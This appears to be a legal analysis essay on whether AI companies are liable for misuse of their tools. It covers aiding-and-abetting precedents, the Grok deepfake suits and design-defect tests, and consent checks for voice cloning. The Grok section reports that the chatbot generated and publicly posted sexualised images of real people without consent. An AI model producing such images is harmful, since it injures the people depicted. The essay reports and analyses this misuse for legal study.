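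Mexico's main allegation was more specific: that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law and kept supplying them. Kagan found this implausible because the manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico itself had not named the rogue dealers. She also doubted that supplying a known rogue dealer could ever, by itself, be aiding and abetting. Mexico itself alleged that the manufacturers sold to every dealer on equivalent terms.

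She contrasted this with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld a mail-order pharmacy's conviction for helping a small-town doctor supply narcotics illegally. The pharmacy had taken an active part in the doctor's business. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but the pharmacy was selling this one 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It pressed him to buy and offered him discounts on his largest orders, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

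The appeals court had seen Mexico's case very differently. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* recounts the court's hypothetical, in which a manufacturer, a distributor and a dealer stand side by side at the border and pass guns to ten customers, eight of them well-known cartel agents. The manufacturer watches, adjusts its advertising to please the cartel and hands over more guns. That would probably be aiding and abetting, but in this example the manufacturer can see the customers and changes its conduct to suit them, which are the facts Kagan found missing.

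### Designs that criminals like

Mexico also argued that the manufacturers designed and marketed guns to appeal to the cartels, citing military-style rifles, Colt pistols with names such as "El Jefe", and one engraved with an image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. Kagan answered that the rifles were widely legal and popular with ordinary buyers, and that the pistols might appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans. She accepted that the manufacturers had not tried to make serial numbers that criminals could not remove, but said that federal law did not require them to and that this failure did not show they had joined in a crime.

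This reasoning would protect most features of a voice-cloning tool. Fraudsters value a cloned voice that can sob convincingly, but so do game studios and audiobook producers. Leaving out a watermark, a signal that marks speech as synthetic, resembles leaving out a permanent serial number, at least where no law requires one. Advertising on a fraud forum would still count against the company, as it would under *Cox*.

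### How much intent a civil claim needs

*Atchley* tests how far these rulings protect a company that dealt with one wrongdoer on unusual terms. American victims of attacks in Iraq allege that drug and medical-device companies paid bribes, typically 20% of the contract price, to win business from the Iraqi health ministry while a militia, Jaysh al-Mahdi, controlled it. They say the companies also supplied free drugs off the books, which the militia sold to pay for attacks, and continued both practices for years after news reports had described where the money went. Nobody has proved these allegations at trial.

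Pillard allowed the claim to proceed. Because the victims could not trace any particular bribe to any particular bomb, they needed stronger evidence of guilt, which the companies' special dealings with the militia supplied. She also held that the victims had to show that the companies knew their help would be used for further attacks or would make them materially more likely, but not that the companies wanted the attacks to succeed. She noted that courts have long required less intent in civil cases than in criminal ones.

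The companies dispute this. AstraZeneca's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to decide whether a company can be liable without wanting to help the attacks succeed. On 9 November 2026, the justices asked the Trump administration for its views on the appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Terror Suit Against Drugmakers Draws US Supreme Court Inquiry* (2026). The precedents support both sides to some extent. *Reading Minds*, a note in the *Columbia Law Review*, observes that courts have drawn meaningfully different tests of intent from much the same cases.

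### A voice-cloning company at three stages of knowledge

Suppose a company runs a voice-cloning service on its own servers, and one customer uses it to imitate people's relatives in ransom calls. At first the company knows about fraud only in general terms. Its staff have read the FBI's figures and estimate that one clone in 10,000 is used in a scam. The company could require proof of consent but has chosen not to. A victim can show a much closer link between the service and the crime than Alassaf's family could, because the caller used the cloned voice to commit the fraud. Even so, her aiding-and-abetting claim would very probably fail, because the company knew of no particular fraud and treated this customer like all the others.

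In April, three families report the customer's account and send recordings of the calls. An employee matches the recordings to clips the account generated, but the company does nothing. In May the same account orders another voice, and a fourth family pays a ransom.

The company would rely on Kagan's doubt that supplying a known lawbreaker on ordinary terms is ever enough, and it would call its failure to close the account mere inaction. The fourth family has a decent answer. The gun makers were two steps removed from the dealers, and Mexico couldn't show that they knew which dealers were breaking the law. This company deals directly with the customer, knows what he is doing, and generated a new voice for him after the warning, which is an act and not an omission. Pillard cites an older decision under which liability for helping by staying silent may require a conscious intent to assist,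 while liability for active help requires less. Transnational Litigation Blog similarly suggests that *Taamneh* may protect banks less than social networks, because banks know more about their customers.

Liability plausibly begins with the speech the company generates after someone there has read a specific, credible report. A judge who followed Pillard could well let the fourth family's claim proceed, while one who applied Kagan's criminal test might dismiss it. The first three families would have no such claim, because the company did not know about the account when it made the voices used against them. The company could not rely on leaving reports unread as a defence, because courts often treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge.

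At the third stage, the company gives the account special help. An account manager who has seen the reports lifts the limit on new voices, offers a volume discount, explains how to make a clone sound frightened over a bad phone line, or opens a new account after the security team closes the old one. These facts are close to those in *Direct Sales*, and the company would probably be liable under either judge's approach. The manager's knowledge is still essential, because giving a discount to a customer she believes is an audiobook studio is ordinary business, however the customer uses the voices.

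Once a company is an accomplice, its liability can extend beyond the wrong it had in mind. Hamilton helped with burglary and was liable for a killing. A voice-cloning company that knowingly helped a customer deceive banks might likewise have to pay a family the customer threatened with ransom calls, if a court thought the calls were a foreseeable extension of the same scheme. A developer that only licensed its model to the voice-cloning company would be much safer, since its position would be roughly the same as the gun makers' unless someone had sent it the reports.

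### What the two rulings leave open

*Taamneh* interprets an anti-terrorism statute, and *Smith & Wesson* rests on a gun statute and the federal criminal law of accomplices. Neither binds a state court applying its own common law. Many states follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which a defendant is liable if it knew that another person's conduct was a breach of duty and gave substantial assistance or encouragement. That wording doesn't mention wanting the wrong to succeed. State judges may still find the federal rulings persuasive, particularly *Taamneh*, because Thomas drew his test from the common law. The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit over fraudulent advertisements, have brought an aiding-and-abetting claim under state common law.

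The early end of these cases is also a practical problem for victims. Tripp and Masterson (2025) point out in *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* that the Court dismissed both before discovery, the stage when a plaintiff can demand the defendant's internal documents. A ransom victim rarely knows which service made the voice, let alone who complained about the account, and the company holds the records she would need to find out. Her best evidence may come from the police or from other victims. Mexico's separate suit against five Arizona gun dealers went further, reaching discovery by June 2025.

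Neither ruling decided whether a company was negligent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* explains that Mexico relied on aiding and abetting because the gun statute prevented it from winning on negligence alone, and that the Court therefore did not consider whether the manufacturers had been negligent. That statute protects only the firearms industry, so someone harmed through a voice company's tool can still bring negligence and design-defect claims, which don't require proof of intent.

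## The Grok suits and the design-defect claim

Two suits over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, centre on negligence and design defect, the claims that *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* left open. xAI also owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI became part of Musk's SpaceX in February 2026 and was renamed SpaceXAI in July, but the suits use the old name. Anyone on X can instruct Grok by tagging its account in a post, and the account replies publicly.

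### From open access to restriction

At first only paying subscribers could have Grok edit a picture this way. On 24 December 2025 xAI opened the feature to every X user, so anybody could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask for a changed version. Users soon asked for sexualised versions of photographs of real people, many of them women, and Grok's account posted the results.

On 8 January 2026 xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers again. Delouya and Gold report in *Mother of Elon Musk's son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* that the following week it confirmed Grok would stop editing "images of real people in revealing clothing" on X. *Class Action Complaint* (Rios, Drake and Hannaway, 2026), which opened one of the two suits, alleges that the new rule limited such images in some places, including Britain, but did nothing to stop them in the United States.

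The filing cites two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok posted. The *New York Times* reviewed more than 4.4 million images that Grok's account posted over nine days and concluded that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, most likely sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a sample of 20,000 images and extrapolated to the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted over eleven days. It estimated that 65%, or just over three million, sexualised women, men or children. Neither estimate shows how many of the people depicted were real or had not consented, so neither gives the number of victims.

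Rios and her colleagues also say that requests did not slow down once xAI started charging. They cite researchers who estimated on 9 January that Grok was still producing 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour. But the *New York Times* figure for the earlier period works out at more than 8,000 an hour. The comparison is rough because the estimates used different methods, but it suggests that charging may have stopped much of the abuse. Charging also meant that xAI earned money from the users who carried on, and that it had their payment details.

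### Doe, St. Clair and xAI's answers

Jane Doe, of South Carolina, posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on X on 2 January. The next morning she found that another user had asked Grok for a revealing version and that Grok's account had published it, with no mark showing it was fake. She reported the image several times a day. X removed it on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She says she suffered severe distress, feared for her job and lost about five hours of paid work.

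On 23 January she filed a proposed class action in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of everyone in the United States whom Grok had depicted in this way without consent. The first of her eleven claims is strict liability for defective design. The others include negligence, public nuisance, defamation, invasion of privacy and the use of her likeness for profit. She alleges four design faults: Grok had no safeguard to ensure that people appeared in sexualised images only with their consent, it made such images on request, it published them, and it could not delete its own posts when the person depicted complained.

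By July the case had four plaintiffs, three of them X users, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The fourth, whom the court papers call South Carolina Roe, says her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child, and nobody posted them on X. Her claim therefore depends on Grok having made the images, whereas Doe can also complain that Grok published hers.

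Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York on 14 January. Her claims include defective design, manufacturing defect, marketing defect, negligence and unjust enrichment, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). She alleges that after she complained, Grok generated many more images of her and X stopped her earning money from her account. If she can prove this, she will have shown that xAI knew a particular person was being abused and let it continue. That knowledge is much more specific than what the plaintiffs in *Taamneh* could show.

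xAI has so far fought mainly over which court should hear the cases, and when. Since November 2024 X's terms have required users to sue in the Northern District of Texas, although the company has its headquarters in a different district. xAI argued that the three plaintiffs with X accounts had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and had gone on using the site. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later revisions. xAI also asked Judge Casey Pitts to pause the case during related criminal proceedings.

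On 30 July, Pitts let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). On 28 September, he refused to pause the case or send it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

St. Clair has done worse. In January the New York judge denied her emergency relief but ordered xAI to explain why he should not grant it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). He later ordered the case transferred to Texas. In July he declined to pause the transfer while she asked an appeals court to stop it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). xAI has also sued her in Texas for breaking its terms by suing in New York. She called this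 "jurisdictional bullying" and asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). The judge there, Reed O'Connor, has owned Tesla stock and has sometimes declined to step aside from cases involving X, according to Fortune (2026).

As of early December 2026, neither court appears to have ruled on whether Grok's design was defective. xAI showed its view of who is responsible most clearly in August, when it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms. Police had already arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes the suit as apparently the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. A user who breaks the terms may well be liable, but tort law often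 holds two parties liable for one injury, so a finding against the user would not clear xAI.

### When a design is defective

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plans, such as a hairline crack in one bottle. A design defect is a danger in the plans themselves, so every unit has it. Doe pleads a manufacturing defect only as an alternative. That claim would help her if xAI said that the images broke its own rules, because she could then answer that Grok had not worked as xAI intended.

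Plaintiffs can challenge a design through strict liability, negligence or both. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, which helps a plaintiff injured by a cracked bottle because they don't have to explain how the crack got there. It helps less with a design claim, because the jury usually has to compare the design with a safer one, much as it would in a negligence case. But under strict liability, Doe would not have to prove which person at xAI was careless.

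Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is awkward to apply to Grok, because the user who asked for the image got exactly what he expected. Doe could reply that California has protected bystanders as well as buyers since 1969, and that people who post an ordinary photograph do not expect the site's own chatbot to publish a sexualised version of it. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court confined the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. A judge might decide that the performance of image filters is too technical for the test.

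Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits. The factors the same court listed in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) include how serious and how likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and its drawbacks for the product and its users. That safer design is the reasonable alternative design that Menell and Nimmer wanted courts to look for in copyright cases.

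Lawyers often express the comparison with Learned Hand's formula, counting the loss to lawful users as part of the burden. It also matters which designs the jury compares. Suppose, for example, that Grok receives 10,000 requests to edit photographs of real people, and 1,000 of them are abusive. Each abusive image does $50 of harm, and each refused lawful request costs the user $5.

| Design | Abusive requests stopped | Lawful requests refused | Harm prevented | Cost to lawful users |
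|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse sexualised edits | 900 | 100 | $45,000 | $500 |
| Refuse every edit of a real person | 1,000 | 9,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 |

Even if the narrow filter cost a few hundred dollars to run, leaving it out would be a defect. The broad rule also looks worthwhile compared with no filter, because it prevents $50,000 of harm at a cost of $45,000. But compared with the narrow filter, it prevents only $5,000 more harm and costs lawful users another $44,500, so a developer that chose the narrow filter would have a sound design. A plaintiff's lawyer would naturally compare the broad rule with no filter, so the developer's lawyer would have to make sure the jury saw the narrow filter's figures in the middle row.

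States differ on who must prove all this. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In South Carolina, where Doe lives, the plaintiff must prove that a feasible alternative existed. Her lawyers therefore ask the court to apply California law to everyone and offer South Carolina law only as a fallback. A Texas statute requires the plaintiff to prove a safer design, so St. Clair's claim may become harder to prove if the transfer to Texas leads the court to apply Texas law.

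### What a safer Grok would have done

Rios and colleagues list five precautions they say other companies use. OpenAI and Google remove sexual and abusive content from the images they use to train their generators. Many companies pay outside experts to attack a new model before release, a practice called red teaming. Software can screen each prompt and refuse a suspicious one. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every request, can forbid images of this kind. A classifier can inspect each finished image before anyone sees it. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, which, according to the filing, told Grok that, unless stated otherwise, there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content".

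The lawyers overstate the effect of several of these precautions when they say that, if xAI had used them properly, the images "would never have been created". Red teaming finds weaknesses but doesn't block any images until someone fixes them. Cleaning the training data makes a model less likely to produce nudity in general, including in lawful art, but may do little about images that are revealing without being nude. Screening prompts and classifying images would be much easier to defend at trial, because an expert could run Doe's photograph and the other user's request through a filter of the kind available in December 2025 and show the jury the result. A classifier would have had an unusually good chance of catching the edited image, since Grok had the original photograph to compare it with.

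Two of Doe's proposals don't depend on recognising sexual content in advance. Grok could have sent the edited picture privately to the user who requested it, and it could have deleted its own post when the person depicted objected. Neither change would have inconvenienced lawful users much. They would have limited Doe's injury but not prevented it, and would not have helped Roe.

xAI's own restriction in January is good evidence that a safer design was feasible, particularly if the rule worked in Britain within days of the outcry. Federal rules of evidence limit how Doe can use it. She cannot offer a later fix as proof that the earlier design was defective, but she can offer it to prove feasibility if xAI claims that no such safeguard was practical. xAI may therefore choose to concede feasibility and argue about cost.

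The misuse was also easy to foresee. According to the filing, NBC News found sexual deepfakes of popular TikTok users on X as early as June 2023. In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode that an employee advertised as able to produce nudity, and a reporter soon obtained sexualised videos of a famous singer without asking for them. The "spicy" mode alone would probably not prove inducement, because advertising adult content is not the same as encouraging people to abuse strangers. In a design case, it only has to show that xAI could foresee the likely result of putting an image editor next to people's photographs.

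### Product or speech

Strict liability applies to products, and the Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible personal property. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues concede that software does not fit this definition neatly. However, a Florida court treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product in 2022, and the EU's new product liability directive explicitly includes software.

xAI could add that Doe is really complaining about a picture, and that pictures are expression. It would have a useful precedent in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms became so ill that they needed liver transplants, and a federal appeals court held that they could not sue the publisher in product liability, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The judges contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools,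 and suggested that software which fails to do its job might belong with the charts.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading attempt to draw this line for generative AI. Megan Garcia sued the company for defective design after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, held that the app was a product for claims that arose from "defects in the Character A.I. app" rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. Garcia could therefore pursue her claims that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. Conway also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

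Under Conway's approach, Grok's automatic publishing and its inability to delete posts are plainly defects in the app, because they would be faults whatever the picture showed. It is less clear whether the missing filter is also a defect in the app, since a filter has to examine what a picture expresses. Doe has a good answer to this. She objects that a machine altered her photograph and published the result, not that somebody's ideas misled her, and she would object just as much if nobody had meant to express anything by the picture.

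*K.G.M. v. Meta* shows that a plaintiff can win without settling what counts as a product. A young woman sued Meta, YouTube and other companies in Los Angeles, alleging that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products for strict liability purposes, but she let claims for negligent design continue. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her several million dollars. The jury had to judge the features, not other people's posts. Doe has also pleaded negligence, so a ruling that Grok is not a product would not end her case.

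Features are harder to separate from content in Doe's case because the content itself did the harm. But Grok generated that content, whereas the posts on Instagram came from other users. This difference also weakens any Section 230 defence xAI might raise.

The First Amendment would not necessarily protect xAI even if a court decided the images were speech. Courts already award damages for pictures that defame people, and a sexualised fake of a private person contributes nothing to public debate. Political satire can contribute to that debate, and Gordon-Tapiero and her co-authors accept that manufacturer liability will be hard to apply to political deepfakes, partly because of free speech and partly because harm to democracy has no particular victim who could sue.

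### The argument for manufacturer liability

*Deepfake Liability*, by Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how design-defect law could apply to generative tools. It would treat a tool as defective if anyone can use it to make sexual deepfakes of real people "anonymously, immediately, and untraceably". It proposes two main safeguards. The first is traceability, meaning that each such image carries information leading back to the user who made it. A developer could add a watermark or require people to register before using the tool. The second is non-identifiability, meaning that sexual images do not depict anyone recognisable. A developer might allow users to make sexual images from a written description but not from an uploaded photograph.

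They would require these safeguards only where the danger justifies them, so a user generating an image of an avocado-shaped armchair could remain anonymous. A company that had reasonably installed them would not be liable even if a determined user got around them. A company that had not would owe compensation to the people depicted, because they are foreseeable victims even though they never dealt with the company.

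The Grok episode is poor evidence for relying on traceability. Users made their requests in public posts from their own accounts, and the abuse still reached an enormous scale. This was a weak form of traceability because many X accounts use false names, and tying accounts to real identities might deter more people. Non-identifiability would have protected Doe by stopping Grok from working on her photograph. But the paper's example of how to achieve it would not protect celebrities, whom a model may recognise by name, so a developer would also need to block names.

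Causation is the first difficulty for their proposal. The company can say that a third party chose to make the image. In reply, the article compares the company to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable if a child picks it up and shoots another child. The analogy fits the schoolchildren who most concern the authors, but most X users are adults who know what they are asking for. Doe would do better to rely on the Restatement's rule on intervening acts, because this misuse was the danger that made the design unreasonable.

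xAI could also argue, as the voice app could against Del Mastro, that a user whom Grok refused would simply have gone to another tool. The authors reply that safeguards create friction, meaning small obstacles that deter casual users even though determined ones get past them. This is plausible, and the apparent fall in images after xAI began charging is some evidence for it. But friction is a claim about large numbers of users, and a court has to decide what would have happened to one plaintiff. If a safeguard would have deterred four users in five, each victim can say that she would more likely than not have escaped. If it would have deterred only one in five, no victim can say so on those figures alone, even though xAI could have prevented hundreds of thousands of images. The plaintiff would then need evidence about the particular user, such as a public request that looks like a passing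 joke.

### Distress without physical injury

Product liability law developed around physical injuries, and courts usually compensate emotional harm only when it results from a physical one. Doe alleges distress, harm to her reputation and a few hours' lost pay. The article argues that courts limit claims for emotional harm mainly to prevent an unmanageable number of plaintiffs, and that this worry does not arise here because each image has one obvious victim. That removes one reason for the rule, but courts have others, including the difficulty of checking how serious distress is. The image itself helps with this, since jurors can see why anyone would be distressed by it.

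Even so, a judge may prefer to leave such harm to defamation and invasion of privacy, which already compensate humiliation without physical injury. But those torts generally require some fault towards Doe in particular, and xAI will say that nobody at the company knew her picture existed. The product claim requires less proof of fault but may not cover her kind of harm. Her lawyers have pleaded both product and privacy claims, and she needs only one to succeed.

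Californian law offers Doe another route. A company that knowingly uses a person's likeness to sell its products owes that person $750 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use. For a class of 10,000 people, the minimum would be $7.5 million, and the court would not have to value each person's humiliation. However, Doe would have to prove that xAI used her likeness knowingly and did so to sell Grok. The connection with sales is stronger for images that users made after 8 January, when they had to pay, but Grok made hers on or just before 3 January.

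Gordon-Tapiero and her co-authors suggest avoiding the problem by claiming the company's profits instead of the victim's losses. Under a modest version, the company gives up what it saved by leaving out the safeguards. Under a harsher version, which they admit is extreme, it gives up everything it earned from the unsafe product. The modest version is easier to calculate, because an expert can estimate what a classifier would have cost. The harsher one would require a court to decide how much of an X subscription, which starts at $8 a month and includes much else, people paid for image editing.

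The EU's directive would not solve this problem, because it covers damage to psychological health only if the damage is medically recognised. Under the directive, a victim diagnosed with depression could claim, but one who was only humiliated and angry could not.

### Lawful images

Any safeguard strong enough to stop this abuse will also block some lawful images. A swimwear shop may want to retouch photographs of its models, and people edit revealing photographs of themselves. Adult performers make sexual images of themselves for a living, and cartoonists have drawn politicians naked for centuries. xAI's January 2026 restriction, as the company described it, covered real people in general, with no exception for those who had consented.

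The loss is smaller than it first appears, because the jury counts only what users lose from the particular safeguard, and most photo editing isn't sexual. Traceability exposes users' identities, which matters to someone who mocks a powerful person, so the article would require it only for images of real people. That rule would still cover a lot of satire, so one limited to sexual images of real people would be easier to defend.

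The remaining difficulty is that a filter can detect that a picture shows a real person and that the edit is sexual, but it cannot determine from the picture whether that person consented. A developer can refuse all such edits, as xAI said it would, and lose consenting models and performers as customers. Otherwise it has to ask for proof that the person depicted made or approved the request. Voice-cloning companies face the same choice with every recording a customer uploads, and some have built such checks into their products.

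## Voice-cloning services and proof of consent

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of the state's voters received a call from what sounded like President Biden. The voice dismissed Republican efforts to get Democrats to vote in the Republican primary as "a bunch of malarkey" and told listeners to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording from Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans. Carpenter told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. The voice-security company Pindrop estimated a 99% likelihood that the recording came from ElevenLabs, a leading commercial voice-cloning service, and Carpenter confirmed that it did.

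### Penalties for the caller and the carrier

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, pursued Kramer and Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls. Lingo settled in August 2024 for $1 million, half of what the FCC first sought, according to WBUR (2024). The next month, the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Kramer $6 million. Both cases concerned the caller ID, which showed the home number of a Democratic activist. As Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024) explains, neither proposed fine was based on the cloned voice, although the FCC ruled soon after the calls that AI-generated speech counts as an artificial voice under the federal robocall law.

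New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

The League of Women Voters and three people who received the call sued Kramer, Lingo and two companies that helped distribute it. The companies settled, and Kramer never responded. All three voters had recognised the call as a fake and voted anyway, but the statutes they sued under set fixed damages. A magistrate judge recommended awarding each voter $500 under the robocall law and $2,000 under two state election laws, with both amounts tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly (U.S. District Court for the District of New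 Hampshire, *Report and Recommendation*, 2025). In November 2025 the court ordered Kramer to pay the resulting $22,500. He told reporters that he would pay neither that nor the FCC fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Kramer does not yet have to pay the fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. AT&T* that the FCC can assess such penalties without a jury, but only because a company or person owes nothing until the government sues and wins at a new trial before a jury (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders*, 2026).

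ElevenLabs suspended the account after tracing the recording to its creator, according to a person quoted in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). Neither the FCC nor the voters pursued the company. The laws they used mostly regulate telephone calls, and ElevenLabs made none. A negligence claim would not have helped the three voters either, because they had suffered no loss that courts ordinarily compensate. A family that pays a ransom because of a cloned voice does have a loss to claim, and its lawyer would ask what the service did to check that the speaker had consented.

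### Six products, four ticked boxes

In March 2025, researchers at Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried to clone a colleague's voice on six services using existing recordings. They also read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions, which some did not answer, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked customers only to tick a box saying that the speaker had given permission. Resemble AI required a live recording, but researchers easily got round this, according to NBC Miami. Descript required the speaker to record a specific statement of consent, which NBC Miami called a somewhat effective safeguard. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* counts four failures, while Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* counts five products with easily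 bypassed safeguards because it includes Resemble AI.

A test of this size shows whether a product has a safeguard and whether one determined person can defeat it, but not how often the safeguard fails, which matters more in a lawsuit.

Some of the products have changed. Later in 2025 ElevenLabs listed customer screening, a spoken challenge and a block on public figures among its safeguards, according to Biometric Update. In April 2026, responding to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, a company spokesperson also mentioned automated and human reviews for policy violations, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). Hassan had also written to LOVO, Speechify and VEED. In the letters, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, she asked whether customers must record the speaker in real time, how many attempts at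 unauthorised cloning each company had detected, and how many of those it had caught only after the clone was made.

Speechify now asks customers to read out a script before it clones a voice, but this step appears to have little effect. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, describes tests in which the software accepted speech that did not match the script. The customer then ticks a box, as before. The testers cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had the clone deliver the 2024 robocall message. They also generated the voice of a panicked grandchild begging for $5,000 in bail money, and no filter or warning stopped them. The complaint is an advocacy group's account, and Speechify may dispute it.

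If the account is right, a design claim against Speechify would be unusually simple. The company already shows users a script and records them reading it, so it needs only software to check the recording against the script. It already sells a voice assistant that turns speech into text, which is most of what that check requires. Speechify would have trouble persuading a jury that adding the check was impractical.

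### How a service can check consent

Self-declaration, where the customer ticks a box to confirm they have consent, costs almost nothing and turns no lawful customer away. It may stop someone who hadn't thought about permission, and it gives the company grounds to close the account of anyone who lied. It won't stop fraudsters, who already intend to deceive people. The researchers met no meaningful barrier at any of the four services that relied on it.

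A live reading requires evidence of consent from the speaker. The service generates a new sentence, so that no recording of anyone saying it should exist, and the speaker has a short time to read it into a microphone. Speech-recognition software checks the words against the script. Other software converts the reading and the uploaded sample into two lists of numbers, one describing each voice, and measures how similar they are. If they are similar enough, the service treats the voices as the same person's and makes the clone. Both checks are necessary because a customer could otherwise submit an old recording of the speaker or read the sentence in their own voice.

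A voice-cloning company has to decide how closely a speaker's recorded consent must match the voice being cloned. A strict threshold rejects genuine speakers who have a cold or a poor microphone, while a loose one accepts siblings who sound alike. Even with a well-chosen threshold, a match shows only that the speaker agreed to something. A narrator who lends her voice to one audiobook has not agreed to advertise a casino, so the consent statement should name the customer and the purpose.

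Live readings cost little to run because software handles them. The main burden is on people who cannot give one. Someone who has lost their speech to motor neurone disease may want a clone more than any other customer, and may have years of old recordings to make it from. A widow who wants to hear her late husband's voice, or a studio dubbing a dead actor, cannot get a live reading from the speaker either.

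Companies can handle these cases by hand. An employee could look at a doctor's letter or proof that the customer is the heir, and ask where the recordings came from. Consumer Reports suggested that companies consider supervised cloning of this kind instead of do-it-yourself products. Staff time is expensive, but a company could use it only for exceptions and keep the automatic check for everybody else. Supervision does not help satirists much, because a politician is unlikely to agree to be mocked.

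Identity documents show who the customer is, but not whether the speaker agreed to be cloned. The service asks for a passport or driving licence, compares the photograph with a live picture and links the account to the name. A man can pass this check honestly and still clone his ex-wife's voice without her consent. But he knows that she could trace him, and a fraud victim such as Deborah Del Mastro would have somebody to sue. Most of the services in the 2025 test asked for only a name and an email address.

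The Consumer Federation of America describes basic identity checks as widely available and affordable. The fee may be affordable, but the company also has to keep the documents secure. Some honest customers have no documents, and others will refuse to provide them. An anonymous satirist living under a repressive government, for example, would have good reason not to send a passport to a foreign company. Requiring a payment card, as Consumer Reports recommended, is less of a burden but gives weaker evidence of who the customer is.

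Some companies use blocklists to protect particular people. The company stores measurements of the voices of politicians and celebrities, compares every upload with them and refuses a match. ElevenLabs calls these "no-go voices". A working list that included Biden would have prevented the New Hampshire recording, at least on that service. It would not have protected Del Mastro's daughter, because a company cannot list everyone whose voice might be used to deceive their parents. Lists also need constant updating, and people who happen to sound like a celebrity need a way to appeal. Blocklists restrict satirists most, since they imitate the people on the list.

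The best-known failure rate for such safeguards is now old and comes from a 2024 study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (Michigan Public, 2024) reports that the center tried to make six popular tools produce false statements about elections in the voices of eight politicians, and got a convincing recording in 193 of 240 attempts (80%). The tools had different safeguards, and some had hardly any, so the figure is weak evidence of how well a carefully maintained blocklist works. Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs to estimate how often its block succeeds.

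Account tracing begins after a suspicious recording surfaces. The company uses detection software to decide whether its own model made the recording, and a watermark can make this step more reliable. It then searches its logs for the words and the voice to find the account, which it can close while preserving the evidence for the police. ElevenLabs had released a detector in 2023, according to PolitiFact, and the company suspended the account behind the Biden recording within days, but by then the calls had reached thousands of people. Tracing therefore does more to prevent later frauds than the first one.

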